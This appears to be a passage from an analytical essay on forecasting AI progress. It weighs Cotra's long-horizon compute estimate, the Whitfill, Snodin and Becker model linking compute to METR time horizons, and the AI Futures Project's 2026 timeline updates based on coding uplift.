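The estimate of algorithmic progress is the less certain part. Researchers usually measure this progress by how much less compute a new method needs to reach the same score on a test, and the tests they use may not measure long-horizon skills. If algorithms have improved more slowly for those skills, the long-horizon requirement will be met later than the table shows. The threefold annual gain may also already include curricula and imitation, since both are improvements in training methods. If it does, a forecaster who also chose a shorter horizon because of them would count the same compute savings twice.

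### Whether present abilities count against long horizons

Taken literally, the estimate of 10³⁸ FLOP applies to a model that makes the economy grow ten times faster. No model has done that, so nothing AI systems can do today contradicts the estimate. Cotra also expected models trained on short horizons to be useful well before one did.

But if models keep gaining abilities that were supposed to require long trials, while using a tiny fraction of the compute, the estimate becomes less plausible even before anyone reaches the threshold. It is unclear whether week-long software tasks are among those abilities.

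Cotra's formula doesn't clearly rule out long horizons at present levels of compute. Suppose a hypothetical model has 100 billion parameters and processes 5 tokens per subjective second, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. With a horizon of a 40-hour working week, the formula would require about 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP to train it, a tenth of the estimated effective compute of the largest run. With a trillion parameters, it would require about 10³¹ FLOP, about seven times as much as that run used. Developers of the leading models rarely publish their models' sizes, so this comparison can't settle the question.

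Many impressive results also come from tasks with frequent feedback. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* covers software engineering (SWE) tasks that a program can easily check and that need few new ideas. It forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI systems will complete half of such tasks that would take a person years or decades. For them to succeed 90% of the time, the tasks would have to be much shorter, more like hours or days. A person might need years to finish one of the longer tasks, but the model can run a test and find out within minutes whether its last change worked. These results are good evidence against using human working time as the horizon in Cotra's formula, but much weaker evidence about tasks where nobody can check the work until the end.

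Cotra now doubts that very long tasks are a separate kind of problem. In March 2026, she called her recent software forecasts too conservative and pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's collection that would take people more than eight hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she guessed that time horizons on such tasks would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

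She then suggested that longer tasks are easier to divide. A person debugging one failing test can't hand each line to someone else, because every step depends on the ones before. A month-long project is easier to split up, and a project that takes several years of work nearly always has separate milestones and teams. If this holds in general, a system that reliably completes 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the work.

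In Cotra's formula, a horizon of 80 hours takes about a hundredth of the compute that a horizon of one subjective year does. This would bring the forecast forward by two years at 10.7-fold annual growth, or nearly four at 3.6-fold. But Cotra doubts that dividing up the work would succeed completely. She suggests that splitting a six-month project into pieces that need no knowledge of the whole might itself take two months. Two working months are about 1.2 million seconds, just inside her original long-horizon range.

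Current AI abilities therefore count against the long-horizon estimate for software and similar work, which people can check and divide into parts. They are weak evidence about the ability she based the estimate on, learning an unfamiliar field over months. The lower threshold she adopted in 2022, automating AI research, depends much more on software and similar work.

### A model without horizon length

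*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, avoids the question of how long training trials need to be. It connects compute directly to METR's time horizon, using two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the gain from better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F is some function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation gives how fast algorithms improve, which depends on E, the compute researchers use for experiments. λ (lambda) measures how much extra experiments help, and β (beta) measures how much harder further improvement gets as algorithms get better.

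Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E^λ rises faster than A^β, algorithms improve faster until A^β catches up. If A^β rises faster, their growth slows. The growth rate of A therefore settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training compute and experimental compute also grow at the same rate, then:

Growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

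γ (gamma) is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Growth here is logarithmic, so halving a growth rate of fourfold a year gives twofold a year. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and his co-authors infer that γ was constant, which means that F is a power law. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of time horizons.

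They estimate γ at about 0.45 and take λ/β to be about 0.95. Doubling both kinds of compute would make the time horizon about 1.85 times longer. With the same algorithms, ten times more training compute would make it only 2.8 times longer, and a tenfold longer time horizon would take about 160 times more compute. In Cotra's formula, a tenfold longer horizon takes only ten times more compute, but the two figures measure different things. The estimate of γ comes from comparing smaller and larger models of the same family, so it reflects how much a model gains from more training compute in general, not how much compute longer training attempts need.

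Those families were Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose models use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. The researchers measured the Llama models on METR's tasks and also estimated time horizons from other benchmarks. On logarithmic scales, straight lines with a single shared slope explained about 91% of the variation within the groups they compared. This rose to 95% after they accounted for some models having trained on more text than was efficient for their size. The largest models did slightly worse than the lines predicted.

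### Projected delays if compute slows

For their forecast, the researchers used OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data to reconstruct the company's spending on training and experiments from 2018 to 2025, then converted it to FLOP. For later years, they used OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, as reported by The Information. Under these projections, compute keeps growing at about its past rate until around 2028 and then slows. The researchers assumed that growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 rate.

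| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth slows. A model in which compute has diminishing returns for time horizons fits the Llama and Qwen results slightly better, and it lengthens the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

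The conclusion that compute drives time horizons depends heavily on the two equations. Any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years will look proportional, even if neither affects the other. OpenAI's staff also grew steadily, about 1.6-fold a year, as did many other things in the industry. The trends alone can't show which of these made time horizons longer.

When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the second equation, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But that result still assumes the same general model of research. The comparison within model families is better evidence of cause, because it varies compute while keeping algorithms nearly the same. However, it tests only the first equation, and Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish their theory from others in which γ is constant.

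The recent growth in time horizons is also hard to reconcile with the model. On METR's newer tasks, time horizons have grown about 17-fold a year since 2024. Under the estimates above, that would require compute to grow about 25-fold a year, but Epoch AI measured 3.6-fold annual growth in training compute. Some of the apparent speed-up is due to METR's change of tasks, but developers may also have found ways, such as RL, to extend time horizons without a matching increase in total compute.

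The model also assumes that AI systems don't speed up algorithmic progress by doing research themselves. The researchers say the model would stop being accurate once AI systems did.

### How long RL can outgrow total compute

RL compute can grow faster than total training compute only until RL makes up a large part of the total. How soon that happens depends on RL's current share, about which there is little public evidence. In 2025, the AI Futures Project guessed that training was still about 90% next-token prediction, which would mean RL's share was small then.

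Suppose, using invented figures, that RL uses 5% of training compute and grows tenfold a year, while the total grows 3.6-fold. RL's share would rise to 14% after one year and 39% after two, and in the third year RL would need more than all the compute available. If each attempt's compute is proportional to its length and the number of attempts stays the same, the maximum length of an attempt would double every 110 days at first, then every 198 days once RL was using all the training compute.

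These figures are close to METR's recent and long-run doubling times, but the match is not evidence, because the tenfold rate is invented. A real slowdown would also depend on how much of the recent growth in time horizons came from longer attempts.

Developers may be able to postpone the limit by moving compute from experiments to training. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that training uses a tenth of the compute for research and development, citing Epoch AI's finding that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Moving the rest to training would give a one-time tenfold increase in training compute, equal to 1.8 years of growth at 3.6-fold per year. But it would end the experiments that improve algorithms, so a developer would probably move much less.

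No slowdown is visible yet. The most recent doubling time was about 110 days, according to a news report on METR's November 2026 update. Either RL had not yet reached its limit, or it had and better methods were making up for it.

### Forecasts that no longer use horizons

The AI Futures Project originally used METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's new tasks and its results for newer models.

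By August, the group had found better measures. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explained that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about how much faster than exponentially time horizons will grow as effective compute increases, and this can change the forecast greatly.

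They instead gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they extrapolated the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months, and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, which gives a date of May 2028. After considering other evidence, the three forecasters gave medians of November 2027, January 2030 and January 2029.

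They still used compute in their full model, but with reservations. A note in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls the idea that a single amount of training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught". This is also a problem for Cotra's approach, because a model's abilities now depend on how its developer divides compute between pretraining, RL and other stages.

The group's timelines became much shorter in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of this at under 4%. Unless developers deliberately slow down,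 they all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning AI systems that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

The simple models behind this forecast extrapolate coding and research uplift, the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated, and skill at choosing which experiments are worth running ("research taste"). None of them extrapolates time horizons or includes the length of training trials. Their dates range from mid-2027 to mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its full model that matched METR's estimate of the current speed-up, the median date was February 2027.

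Faster progress would also shorten the delay from long horizons. If the growth rate of effective compute rose by a factor of 1.7, needing ten million times more compute would add four years instead of seven. But the forecast for 2027 doesn't have to include this delay if AI systems can learn to do research without many long trials.

That assumption is most likely to fail for research taste, because it may take months or years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste. The tests used tasks whose answers the evaluators could verify, so they don't measure how well the model would choose a direction whose value nobody could check yet.
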